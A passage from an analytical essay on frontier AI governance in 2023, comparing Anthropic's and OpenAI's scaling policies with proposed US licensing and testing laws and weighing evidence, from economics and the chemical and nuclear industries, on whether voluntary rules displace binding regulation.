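| Who judges the tests | Anthropic, with help from outside experts | OpenAI's staff advise and its chief executive decides | Not stated, but the oversight body could audit |
| Outside audit | For security, but only an idea at ASL-4 for the other safeguards | Yes, when OpenAI chooses | Yes, by the oversight body |
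| Data governance | Filters on customers' fine-tuning data, but no programme for training data | Removing some training data is a possible safeguard | Required, with no detail |
| Incident reporting | To other developers at ASL-3, and to the authorities in the worst cases of misuse | To its own leadership and board | Required |
| Power to refuse | Anthropic only | The chief executive, subject to the board | The oversight body, if a required programme is missing |
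| Penalty | None | None | Enforcement and lawsuits over harm, but no stated fine for having no licence |
| Who can change the rules | Anthropic's board, after consulting the trust | The chief executive, subject to the board | Congress |
| Developers not covered | All others, except partners that distribute Anthropic's models | All others | Those with simpler models for low-risk uses |

The companies were much more exact than the senators about testing and safeguards. The senators' framework mentions "pre-deployment testing" only in a single phrase, while Anthropic specified the interval between tests, the number of tries and the threshold score. Anthropic also planned for a model that becomes dangerous during training, which the senators did not. An official writing detailed rules for the licence could have used whole pages of Anthropic's policy.

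Anthropic would already have met some of the senators' conditions, because version 1.0 of its scaling policy amounts to a risk management programme and a testing programme, though only for catastrophes. The policy falls short on data governance and incident reporting. Senator Blumenthal's office also proposed a public database of incidents that consumers and researchers could search, whereas Anthropic would have shared the most sensitive information with other developers.

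One advantage of a licence over the companies' own policies is wider coverage. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* said the company was "unilaterally adopting" its policy and called for all frontier developers to have one. Anthropic could extend its own rules only by contract, to companies that distributed its models. Sixteen companies committed in Seoul to publish such a policy, and four more joined later, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that only twelve had published one by December 2025, none of them Chinese. An American licence would also have had trouble reaching Chinese developers, but it would have covered every developer in the United States, including any that refused to make voluntary commitments.

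Under the licence, an outside body would also judge the developer. OpenAI's auditors could check whether its results were accurate, but they could not block a release, and OpenAI decided how often they came. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the policies of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would still have scored only 54%, though that was three times the median. The two policies of 2023 were more precise than the licensing proposals, but an inspector would have needed much more precision.

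The case for the licence is weaker on sanctions. Neither company's policy contained any penalty, whereas a regulator can withhold a licence. But withholding a licence is a real threat only if companies are penalised for going ahead without one, and the senators had not proposed such a penalty.

### One training run under each set of rules

Suppose a developer last tested a model at 10²⁵ FLOP and now plans a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Assume its methods have not improved, so effective compute equals raw compute.

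Anthropic's rule calls for a test at

4 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

a third of the way through the run. The next would come at 4 × 4 × 10²⁵ = 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which the run never reaches. If the test at 4 × 10²⁵ only just misses the trigger, and the sixfold buffer is accurate, the model becomes dangerous at 2.4 × 10²⁶. The finished model would be half that size.

Anthropic's three-month rule still applies. On a cluster that performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, the training run takes about 35 days, and the test falls around day 12. If the three months count from that test, the next one is due about ten weeks after training ends, when the company might already have released the model. Read literally, the timetable does not require a test of the finished model for ASL-3 abilities before release. To cover that gap, Anthropic relied on the buffer and on its White House promise to red-team new models. OpenAI's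 rule would require tests at about 2, 4 and 8 × 10²⁵ operations, and another after training.

Better methods would require Anthropic to test again sooner. If they made each operation twice as effective, the run would count as 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, and the company would have to test again at 8 × 10²⁵ actual operations.

Now suppose that at 4 × 10²⁵ the model passes three of Anthropic's five autonomy tasks, and the developer has not finished its ASL-3 security. Who could stop the run depends on the rules that apply:

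- Anthropic's policy: the company has to pause. If its managers carried on anyway, its board could intervene, but no outsider could enforce the policy.
- OpenAI's framework: the run could probably continue. One success in ten tries looks like medium autonomy at most, and OpenAI would stop development only if the risk after safeguards was critical. The chief executive could still halt the run, and the board could overrule him either way.
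- Biden's executive order: the planned run exceeds 10²⁶, so the developer has to report it, along with the test result. The reporting rules gave officials no power to stop it.
- The Blumenthal–Hawley licence: the oversight body could refuse a licence if one of the four programmes was missing. If the developer had all four, the test result alone would not be a stated ground for refusal.
- The Center for AI Policy's licence: the regulator could refuse permission before the run began if the planned security was inadequate.

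A developer with no scaling policy would not have had to run the autonomy test, so it would have had no autonomy test result to report under the executive order.

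## What developers said about their policies and the law

In June 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI both told the US government what kind of law they wanted, and by November Anthropic had also explained how its own policy related to one. These statements help show whether each company wanted a law to back up its own rules or hoped those rules would make a law unnecessary.

A developer can describe its voluntary rules as a complement to licensing, a complement to some other regulation, such as compulsory testing, or a substitute for law. It can also describe them without mentioning the law.

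### OpenAI asks for a licence

On 13 April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecoms and internet policy, asked the public how to hold AI developers to account. It received roughly 1,447 written comments (NTIA, 2023). The agency could not create a licence itself, but several companies answered its questions by setting out what they wanted from the government.

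In its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy*, filed on 12 June 2023, OpenAI supported "the development of registration and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models. The company asked for both, whereas Altman's written testimony in May had suggested licensing "or" registration.

Under OpenAI's proposal, developers would have to register training runs that they expected to produce a highly capable model. They would also need a licence to create any model likely to be more capable than models "previously shown to be safe". Licensees might have to assess the risks before release and adopt state-of-the-art security and safeguards. OpenAI also suggested licensing the companies that supply the computing power, as Microsoft had in its blueprint the month before.

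OpenAI's trigger for licensing would rise as models became more capable, so nobody would have to keep revising a compute threshold. If a regulator accepted that GPT-4 was safe, developers would need a licence only for a more capable model, and once that model had a good record, only for something more capable still. However, a company with much worse safeguards than OpenAI's could build a model as capable as GPT-4 without a licence. OpenAI also did not say who would decide that a model was safe, or on what evidence.

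OpenAI saw a role for voluntary commitments on testing, labelling AI-generated content and preventing misuse "even before new laws are fully implemented". On this view, the commitments complement licensing by covering the period until the law is in place.

Altman repeated nearly the same text in his written answers to senators after the May hearing, according to *AI labs statements on governance*, a collection of company statements up to August 2023. He added disclosure to the requirements he supported. The repetition suggests that licensing was a settled company position by the summer, even if it was not one when he first testified.

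The endorsement committed OpenAI to very little. OpenAI supported developing a licence but could still object to any version a legislature proposed, and it wrote that many design questions remained open. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, described the position even more weakly, as a suggestion that licensing "may be necessary" for future models with significant risks.

### Anthropic asks for registration and testing

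Anthropic answered the same consultation in June without asking for a licence. In Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023), the company proposed a sequence of legal duties:

1. Before a large training run, the developer confidentially registers it with its home government. The entry could include the model's size and type, the total computation, the safety plan and the procedures for halting the run.
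2. Auditors or other assessors evaluate the model during training, directly afterwards and again before release.
3. Outside experts red-team the model, as a precondition for releasing it.
4. The developer compares the results with a risk threshold. If the model is below the threshold, the developer verifies that it has complied with existing standards and releases the model.
5. If the model is above the threshold and the safeguards are inadequate, deployment halts and regulators hear about it at once. Somebody then determines what safeguards the model needs "before allowing deployment".

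Anthropic did not specify who would decide whether a model could be released. If the regulator decided, the proposal would amount to licensing, because the state could refuse permission to release a dangerous model. If the developer decided, it would be a proposal for compulsory testing with a duty to stop. Anthropic also listed, as possibilities for the government to explore, "safety verification" of large new training runs, a registry of advanced chips and enforcement against developers who broke the rules.

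In its comment, Anthropic considered 10²⁶ FLOP a plausible stopgap threshold for registration, nearly five months before President Biden's order used the same figure. It also criticised rules based on computation, because the state of the art moves quickly and a model's danger comes from its abilities. The two positions are compatible if officials use the threshold to identify which training runs must be reported, then use tests of a model's abilities to decide what happens next.

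The sequence also closely resembles the scaling policy that Anthropic published in September, under which the company stops when a model reaches a threshold and resumes work once the safeguards are ready. Anthropic had therefore proposed the idea as public policy about three months before it published its own version. This is better evidence that the company saw the two as compatible than anything it wrote about the policy on the day it launched.

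Other parts of the comment would have made a strict licence difficult to operate. Anthropic asked policymakers not to define "static standards", but an applicant for a licence needs to know what it has to prove. Anthropic also wanted auditors and developers, in the near term, to treat the search for a model's hidden abilities as joint scientific research and not as a "compliance exercise", because most of the people who were good at drawing out such abilities worked for the developers. But an official who depends on the applicant's staff to run the test is poorly placed to refuse the licence.

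Anthropic also published *Charting a path to AI accountability*, a shorter version of its filed comment for general readers. One recommendation in the filed comment begins "Require pre-registration for large AI training runs", while the shorter version begins it with "Establish". "Establish" is slightly weaker, since a government could establish a voluntary register, but the difference probably doesn't mean much. The text beneath both headings describes a process for making regulators aware of large runs.

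Google opposed a new agency for AI in its filing that June. It preferred to rely on the regulators that already oversee particular industries, informed by a body such as NIST. This position was closer to IBM's "precision regulation" than to OpenAI's or Anthropic's proposals. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet have scaling policies, so they could not have been offering them in exchange for lighter regulation.

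### Amodei's testimony in July

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, appeared before Blumenthal's subcommittee on 25 July, four days after the companies made their commitments at the White House. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Blumenthal opened by calling those commitments "unspecific and unenforceable". He then listed possible rules, starting with a licensing regime for companies engaged in high-risk AI development, followed by testing and auditing by independent third parties or, preferably, a new public body.

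In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei recommended a "testing and auditing regime" in which new models would have to pass safety tests during development and before release. The tests would give priority to national security threats, such as help with biological weapons. He noted that Anthropic and others had already promised the White House to do such testing. Legislation, he said, could go further by requiring tests for all models and making developers meet a standard before deployment. He also wanted compulsory cybersecurity standards for companies that store frontier models.

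This went further than Anthropic's June comment, which had proposed a risk threshold but warned against static standards. It also went further than the Blumenthal–Hawley framework would in September, since the senators required a testing programme but set no pass mark.

Amodei left open who would decide whether a model had passed its tests. He compared AI models to cars, which their makers certify, and to aeroplanes, which a regulator certifies. A law that treated AI models like cars would require developers to test them, while one that treated them like aeroplanes would be a licensing system.

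Amodei's choice of overseer suggests a system like the one for cars. He proposed NIST because measurement is its job. NIST develops standards and evaluates technology but doesn't license products, so a licensing system would have required Congress to give NIST or another body the power to refuse approval. Amodei did not ask for either in his written testimony, and he did not object to a licensing authority.

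He was much clearer about why voluntary action would not be enough. He argued that even if Anthropic and other responsible developers dealt with the risks they had found, somebody else could build a dangerous model from scratch, steal one or adapt an open one. *The Future is Here*, the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary of the hearing, reports this argument as a claim that private action is insufficient.

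Amodei also warned that strict standards might cause a "substantial slowdown in AI development", and said this "may be a necessary outcome". If he had only wanted to sound cooperative, he would have had little reason to tell senators that the law he was recommending might hold back his own industry. He added that, ideally, the standards would instead make companies compete to be the first to deploy such systems safely.

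### The policy arrives without a position on the law

Anthropic took no position on licensing when it published its scaling policy on 19 September. In Version 1.0, it did not request legislation of any kind or explain what should happen to the policy if a law came into force. The closest it came was to acknowledge that it had designed the commitments in the spirit of ARC Evals' work and of "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the European Union and the United States.

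In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic said it hoped the policy would offer "useful inspiration to policymakers", as well as to non-profit organisations and other companies. It did not favour any particular response from policymakers, who could use the policy in writing a licensing law, a testing law or more voluntary guidelines, or could conclude from it that companies are managing well by themselves.

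Anthropic hoped that if all the leading developers adopted its safety levels as a standard, the result would be a "race to the top", in which companies would have to solve safety problems in order to keep building better models. The September documents explain how good practice could spread through this competition without legislation, and they contain no request for a law. A reader who knew only those documents could reasonably have taken the policy for a substitute for legislation.

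Anthropic did not discuss legislation when it announced its scaling policy. Readers who had followed its submissions in June and July would have known its views, and the company may have seen no need to repeat them in a document about its own conduct. It also used the announcement to reassure customers that the policy would not alter current uses of Claude. But most people first heard of a scaling policy through this announcement, and they had to guess where Anthropic stood on the law.

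In its October reply to the British government, Anthropic said it was "heartened" that ministers had advocated responsible capability scaling. It wanted every frontier developer to adopt such a policy, but again did not ask the government to require one.

The reply to the British government did not mention licensing, but this is very weak evidence of opposition to it, because the government had asked companies about their safety practices, not about legislation. The same would apply to any reply from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Meta that omitted licensing, since they were answering the same request. Ministers later claimed that four of the companies had supported Britain's approach, but a company could give an approving answer about safety practices without agreeing that no law was needed.

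### ARC Evals rewrites a paragraph

Unlike the developers, ARC Evals (now METR) had no frontier model that a licence could delay. But it had developed the idea of scaling policies, was consulting with several parties about it and wanted developers to adopt it. Its statements therefore show how the policies' advocates understood them, and can't be counted as a promise by any company.

ARC Evals (now METR) published its general account of scaling policies on 26 September. On 26 October it revised one of the opening paragraphs, which now includes a statement that such policies are not a substitute for regulation. METR explains in a footnote that readers had worried the post might give the impression that scaling policies were a good substitute for regulation, and that a promise to pause if tests went badly was a good substitute for an immediate pause, if the whole world could reliably carry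 one out.

The footnote does not make clear whether the denial was new or a firmer version of an earlier sentence. Either way, readers had thought the September text could mean the opposite, and ARC Evals changed it in response. In the revised paragraph, ARC Evals also predicts that voluntary commitments will be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI".

The change may have been more in emphasis than in substance. Further down the post, ARC Evals describes voluntary policies as practice for later rules based on dangerous-capability tests, including third-party audits and national regulation. It expected that outsiders would probably want higher safety standards than developers had set for themselves. If this passage was in the original post, ARC Evals was already treating the policies as preparation for law. METR identifies only the opening paragraph as changed in response to readers'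 worries, though it also notes at the end that it edited the post on that date.

ARC Evals also wrote that it had intended scaling policies as a first step for developers "rather than designed for policymakers". By then, policymakers were already discussing responsible scaling, including a California state senator and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, according to METR. The edit came one day before the British government published its guide to safety policies and six days before the Bletchley Park summit began. Officials who had read only the September version could have arrived at the summit with the impression that ARC Evals was trying to correct.

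### Christiano's case for regulation

Paul Christiano, the researcher whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind scaling policies, had published his own answer on 24 October, two days before the edit. He did not think that voluntary policies, even well-written ones, were a substitute for regulation, because some developers would never adopt one, those that did would probably lack adequate oversight, and the public should demand more safety than companies are likely to volunteer.

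Christiano thought the danger was large enough that a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately. Governments that shared his view of the risk might, for example, require developers to add protections before training any model larger than existing ones. This requirement would work like a licence if an official had to confirm that the protections were ready, though Christiano did not call it one. He also suggested that a government might limit how fast the effective compute of frontier models could grow, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had proposed in June.

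Christiano supported the policies and believed they made effective regulation more likely. He said he would have had significant reservations if he had thought the opposite. He also worried that calling the practice "responsible" scaling might give people a false sense of security, and thought someone could fairly object that a private company imposing even a 1% risk of extinction was not being responsible.

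One critic of Christiano's argument feared that Anthropic would persuade governments to turn its policy into law, which would give the company a rule that suits it and push present harms and more established methods of risk management out of the discussion. This would be a form of regulatory capture. Denying that the policy is a substitute for regulation does not answer the concern, because a policy can complement the law and still weaken it if the law copies the policy's gaps. Version 1.0 has some large gaps, since it leaves bias and most privacy questions to Anthropic's other work and gives no outsider the power to refuse.

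### "A prototype" for regulation

At Bletchley Park on 1 November, Amodei said that scaling policies were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it" (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). This was the clearest statement from any developer that year about how a scaling policy related to the law.

But he said Anthropic did not want governments to write its policy literally into law, because the first version was almost certainly flawed in many ways. He expected companies to learn from trying to follow such policies and to improve on one another's. Governments could then take the best elements and turn them into "well-crafted testing and auditing regimes with accountability and oversight".

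The speech called for mandatory testing, as his July testimony had, and did not propose a licence. It was less specific than the testimony, in which he had wanted tests that a model must pass before deployment and had named NIST as the overseer. In November he mentioned neither a pass mark nor an agency. The occasion may explain the difference, because he was giving a short talk about one company's policy to an audience from many countries, and recommending an American agency would have been out of place.

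Amodei said that governments could do their part "in parallel", so he was not asking them to wait until companies had finished experimenting. The word "prototype" could suggest otherwise, and he gave no date by which a prototype should become law. A minister who wanted more time could easily have quoted him. He also hoped for rules that managed the risks without "unduly disrupting the benefits", a goal that nearly everyone in the hall could have endorsed.

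Anthropic's chief executive said he had spent 10–20% of his working time on the policy for three months, writing several drafts from scratch, and that one of his co-founders had spent half of theirs. If those months ended with publication, the work began around the middle of June, and Anthropic was writing its policy while he was asking the Senate for compulsory tests. This overlap counts against the simple account that the company first called for regulation and then came up with a voluntary policy to avoid it.

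Anthropic repeated the point four days later in *Thoughts on the US Executive Order, G7 Code of Conduct* (2023), where it hoped its policy could serve as a prototype for regulation, "though crucially, not as an alternative". Anthropic also praised Biden's order for giving NIST more work on testing and for expanding researchers' access to computing power. The post did not mention the order's duty to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, even though in June Anthropic had proposed registering runs of that size. The omission was odd because this duty was the part of the order that most resembled Anthropic's own request for binding law.

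### The statements sorted

The table covers the two companies that published scaling policies in 2023. The June and July statements came before either policy, so the voluntary measures at issue were the companies' existing safety practices and promises.

| Date | Speaker and audience | Legal duties the speaker supported | Voluntary rules treated as |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic, to the NTIA | Registering large runs, outside testing before release | Complement to other regulation |
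| 12 June | OpenAI, to the NTIA | Registration and licensing | Complement to licensing |
| 25 July | Amodei, to the Senate | Tests that a model must pass before release | Complement to other regulation |
| 19 September | Anthropic, to the public | None mentioned | Silent |
| October | Anthropic, to the UK government | None mentioned | Silent |
| 1 November | Amodei, at Bletchley Park | Testing and auditing | Complement to other regulation |
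| 5 November | Anthropic, to the public | Regulation, with no type specified | Complement to other regulation |

No statement in the table offers voluntary rules as a substitute for law. This is unsurprising, because senators were openly suspicious of technology companies' promises, and a developer that wanted to avoid a law would have had better arguments than promises, such as competition with China or the harm to innovation.

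OpenAI endorsed licensing six months before it published its Preparedness Framework in December. Anthropic already supported binding rules when it launched its policy in September, but it had not connected the two. It explicitly presented the policy as a complement to regulation six weeks later, after ARC Evals had run into trouble over how such policies relate to regulation. Anthropic never tied its policy to licensing.

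OpenAI supported licensing but had weaker rules of its own than Anthropic, which asked for something short of a licence. This may be because OpenAI's licence would have applied only to future models, so endorsing it in June placed little burden on the company, whereas a scaling policy starts to bind the company that publishes it.

Anthropic probably stopped short of licensing in 2023 because it cared about testing and had no firm view on which official should approve models. A less likely explanation is that it doubted the tests were ready, since a licence depends on tests that can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. In July, Amodei told senators that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and the June comment contained many similar warnings. But in the same testimony he asked for a law requiring models to pass such tests, and that law would need reliable tests just as much as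 a licence would.

### Why the statements reveal little about intent

A denial is weak evidence when a sincere company and an insincere one would both make it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer is equally likely to want a law or to want to avoid one. Suppose also that 95% of developers that want a law would deny that their policy is a substitute, and that 90% of those hoping to avoid one would deny it too, since the denial costs them nothing. After hearing the denial, the chance that the developer wants a law is

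0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%.

The listener started at 50% and has learned almost nothing. Amodei's warning about a slowdown is more informative, because a company that hoped to avoid regulation would be less likely to volunteer it. If 30% of sincere developers would give such a warning and only 10% of the others would, the same calculation gives a 75% chance that the speaker is sincere. The numbers are invented, but the two kinds of statement do differ in how informative they are. Even the warning carried fairly little risk in July 2023, when no bill existed that could have slowed anyone down.

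A company's support for a law does not show why the company supports it. OpenAI might have wanted licensing because it feared dangerous models, because a licence would burden the companies trying to catch up with it, or for both reasons. Anthropic argued in November that independent tests would help smaller companies compete with larger ones on safety. Anthropic was then much smaller than Google, so the argument served its interests, though it may also have been correct.

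People within a company also disagree. METR acknowledges that views on regulation varied within ARC Evals, a small organisation, and refers readers separately to the opinions of Christiano and of Beth Barnes, its leader. A company's submission to a government gives one agreed position and usually hides such differences. If some people at Anthropic hoped the policy would lead to a law and others hoped it would prevent one, both groups could accept the phrase "useful inspiration to policymakers".

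## Whether voluntary rules make binding law less likely

Developers' statements about their scaling policies can't establish whether the policies made later law less likely or less strict. In October 2023, Paul Christiano predicted that the policies would instead help bring about effective regulation.

### Christiano's prediction and the case against it

Christiano gave three reasons why scaling policies could help bring about binding law. First, they offer a clear path for improving the rules, because a government can start from what developers already do and then ask for more. Second, they produce information about current practice, which officials can use to design a law or to justify one. A company that calls a safety test impossible will have trouble convincing a minister if its competitor is already running the test. Third, they build momentum and make serious precautions seem legitimate.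 In early 2023 a critic could dismiss halting a training run over a test result as alarmist, but that became harder once a leading developer had promised to do it.

He didn't consider himself an expert on policy, and he based the prediction partly on his impression that people who knew more about it broadly agreed with him. He had also mostly promoted voluntary policies where he thought the likely alternative was less action. If Congress was going to do nothing anyway, the policies had little to displace, but if it was close to passing a licensing law, they could have done real damage.

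Critics thought the policies would make scaling look safe without ensuring that it was. One pointed out that, under Anthropic's policy, the company could keep scaling unless its own staff and trustees judged the risk of catastrophe too high. If the public believed the risk was under control, it would put less pressure on politicians. The same critic feared regulatory capture, with Anthropic's framework becoming law.

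These objections are distinct, since a policy might lead to no law at all or to a law that the companies had in effect written. Either outcome would count against Christiano's prediction of *effective* regulation.

### When a voluntary rule pays for itself

An economic model shows how voluntary rules might displace binding law. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) modelled companies whose customers can campaign for a law, at some cost to themselves. If a company restrains itself, its customers have less to gain from a campaign and may decide not to run one.

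From the company's side, a simplified version of the argument is that a voluntary rule pays if

v < (p₀ − p₁) × L

where v is the cost of the voluntary rule, L is the cost of the law to the company, p₀ is the chance of a law without the voluntary rule and p₁ is the chance with it. Suppose the law would cost 100, and the voluntary rule costs 20 and cuts the chance of a law from 50% to 20%. The expected saving is

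(0.5 − 0.2) × 100 = 30,

which is more than 20, so the company should adopt the rule. Its total expected cost falls from 50 to 40.

A company can save at most p₀ × L. If L is 100 and the chance of a law was only 5%, the company would not spend 20 to save 5. Displacement is therefore a poor explanation for an expensive policy in a country where no law was coming. The British government had ruled out new legislation in March 2023, six months before Anthropic published its policy. A law was more likely in the US after the Senate hearing in May, though Senator Kennedy expected only baby steps.

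A voluntary scheme can also be a sign that a law was never likely. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled schemes in which a government offers companies good publicity and modest technical help for reaching environmental goals. Earlier work had treated such schemes as a cheap way to pre-empt clumsy regulation. Lyon showed that they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out an environmental tax. This account fits the White House commitments of July 2023 at least as well as the view that voluntary rules displace law, since President Biden could not pass a law without Congress. If so, an observer who sees weak voluntary rules and no law might wrongly conclude that the rules prevented the law.

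Scaling policies are an unusually easy way for a developer to try to delay or prevent binding law. A promise to pause may influence legislators as soon as the company publishes it, but most of the burden comes later, and only if a test goes badly. The company can change its policy before then. A developer that wanted only to hold off a law could therefore promise something strict and relax it once legislators had lost interest. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish changes before acting on them, which makes this more embarrassing but doesn't prevent it.

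### Whether the public loses

In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, voluntary rules can displace a law and still leave the public better off. Suppose a law would be worth 60 to the public, and campaigning for it would cost 25. The public would campaign and end up with 35. If a company first adopts voluntary rules worth 40, a law would add only 20, which is less than the cost of a campaign. The public therefore does not campaign and keeps the 40, which is more than the 35 it would have had with the law, and the company avoids regulation.

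This good result depends on the public knowing what the voluntary rules are worth. If the rules are worth 10 but people believe they are worth 40, people still stay at home and end up with 10 instead of 35. This is the mistake critics have in mind when they complain about a false sense of safety. Their objection is serious in AI, where the public would have to judge whether a laboratory's test for bioweapon abilities was any good.

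Maxwell and colleagues also looked for the effect in data on toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their toxic releases when membership rose. This supports the claim that the threat of regulation leads companies to act voluntarily, but it is weaker evidence that voluntary action then prevents a law. Anthropic's timetable also fits the first claim, since the company seems to have started writing its policy about a month after the May hearing.

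*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models activists, a company and a regulator who respond to one another over time. In the model, when the regulator is active, the company regulates itself to pre-empt public rules, while activists boycott it to make those rules more likely. The option of self-regulation saves the cost of administering a law but causes delays. Without an active regulator, companies regulate themselves to avoid or end a boycott, which benefits the activists.

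Delaying a law might do more harm in an industry that changes quickly than in one that changes slowly. If training computation grows fourfold a year, as Heim and Koessler estimated, training runs would become 16 times as large during a two-year delay.

### When a company wants the law

A company may also adopt a strict policy because it wants a law. According to Innes and Sam (2008), a company may voluntarily cut pollution to deter environmental groups from lobbying for tighter standards, or to encourage tighter standards that raise its rivals' costs.

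A numerical example also illustrates the second motive. Suppose a careful developer has already spent 20 on its own safety rules, and a law would make every developer follow similar ones. The law would cost the careful developer another 5 in paperwork. Its careless competitors would have to spend 25, and some of their customers would move to the careful developer, bringing it 15 in profit. The careful developer would be 10 better off under the law, so it should lobby for the bill. A developer whose policy was meant to prevent a law should lobby against the bill, because the law would still cost it 100.

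Both accounts predict that a company will adopt a policy, so the existence of a policy isn't evidence for one over the other. Their predictions differ only in how the company will respond to certain bills. If a bill goes much further than the company's own rules, for example by letting an official refuse permission to train a model, even a company that would welcome a milder law may oppose it. The best test is a bill that would require what the company has already promised. A company that wanted the promise to bind its competitors should support such a bill, while one that valued its freedom to change the promise should oppose it.

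Voluntary rules can also change what a law contains. The table continues the first example, in which a law would originally cost the company 100.

| Effect of the voluntary rule | Chance of a law | Cost of the law | Cost of the rule | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No voluntary rule | 50% | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| The law becomes less likely | 20% | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| The law becomes weaker | 50% | 50 | 20 | 45 |
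| The law becomes more likely but much weaker | 80% | 30 | 20 | 44 |

In the last row, the company saves money even though its policy makes a law more likely. Christiano would be right that the policy had led to regulation, but so would his critics, who say the company got rules to suit itself. Counting the laws that follow a voluntary policy is therefore a bad way to measure displacement. Measuring it means comparing what the laws require with what legislators would otherwise have asked for.

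### Experiments on support for regulation

Researchers can test whether voluntary rules displace binding law by showing people a voluntary scheme and asking what laws they want. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, did this with voters, activists and government officials, three groups that demand environmental rules. They studied activists with help from the conservation group Audubon.

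In the experiments, voters, activists and officials all became less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation when companies joined relatively modest voluntary environmental programmes. The result is most striking for activists, who have more reason than voters to be suspicious of a company's promise, and for officials, who are closer to the decision. Voters might be expected to accept such a promise because they have other things to think about.

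Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary action reduced demand for a law most when every company in the industry joined. This should make people less worried about Anthropic's policy of September 2023, which no other company had adopted, and more worried about joint commitments. Seven companies signed the White House commitments and 16 signed the Seoul ones, so governments could present both as action by the industry. Supporters of scaling policies wanted every frontier developer to adopt one. That would be good for safety if the policies work, but the finding suggests it would also do the most to reduce demand for a law.

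In other experiments, by contrast, public support for a law could rise after companies announced that they were making the change it would require, though the effect depended on people's politics. A plausible explanation is that the announcement alerted people to a problem that might need a law.

The two findings may be compatible, because they concern different laws. Malhotra and colleagues compared a modest voluntary scheme with much stricter regulation. In the other experiments, the law would have required what companies were already doing. If the same difference matters for AI, scaling policies would reduce support for licensing, which goes well beyond them, and increase support for a law that makes developers write and publish such policies. California and New York later passed laws requiring developers to do this. But politicians had other reasons to prefer those laws to licensing,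 including the cost and difficulty of running a licensing authority, so their passage is only suggestive evidence of this effect.

The findings of environmental experiments also may not apply to AI. Americans have had a federal environmental regulator for decades, and most people know roughly what pollution is, but fewer have a settled view of what a safe frontier model would be. Not having one could make them easier to reassure, or it could mean that a company's warning about bioweapons frightens them more than its safeguards comfort them. The experiments also don't capture later events that can change a legislator's mind, such as a bad accident, which could undo the reassuring effect of voluntary policies.

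### Responsible Care

Displacing binding law does much less harm if the voluntary rules work. The American chemical industry provides some of the best evidence on whether they do, because its companies had to report their toxic releases to the government whether or not they had joined the industry's own programme.

The chemical industry's trade association created the Responsible Care programme in 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% over the 1980s. Every member of the association had to join. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, describe six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to follow these practices but did not specify what results they had to achieve. For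 example, a member had to keep reducing waste, but it set its own target and could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's own board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

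King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's pollution with their estimate for a plant of its size in its branch of the industry, because a big factory will usually pollute more than a small one, however well it is run.

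The companies that joined tended to be large and well known, and to pollute more than others in their branch of the industry. Members then improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but few companies had joined or left during the period, so there was little data for this test. They were more confident that the programme had not made its members improve faster.

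The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half. Progress sped up after the programme began, but only among companies outside it. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to the non-members. Alternatively, membership may have protected companies from pressure to improve, which would resemble the false sense of safety that critics of scaling policies feared.

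Companies chose whether to join, which complicates the comparison. Members may have had plants that were harder to clean up, in which case slow progress would be weak evidence about the programme's effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for pressures on a company's other plants that might persuade it to join. For example, local politics in New Jersey might push a company to join without directly changing how much its plant in Louisiana polluted. If the Louisiana plant became cleaner after the company joined for this reason, the programme would probably be the cause.

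The study found no reduction in pollution on average. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee rose by 7–9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting that figure by about 6% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly a year of progress. A small group of plants reduced their pollution because of the programme, but a much larger group increased it.

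Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also report that another researcher, Givel, used previously confidential documents from the trade association to argue that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to stave off regulation. The pollution data can't show whether he was right, or whether Congress would have passed a stricter law without the programme. They do show that if the programme prevented such a law, the public on average got no reduction in pollution in return.

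### The nuclear exception

Self-regulation has a better record in American nuclear power. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects its members' plants, and King and Lenox cite research that found it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. It had fewer members than Responsible Care, and they competed less because of government regulation. The institute also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which one researcher called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute had twice given the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission inspected the plant and ordered it to shut down.

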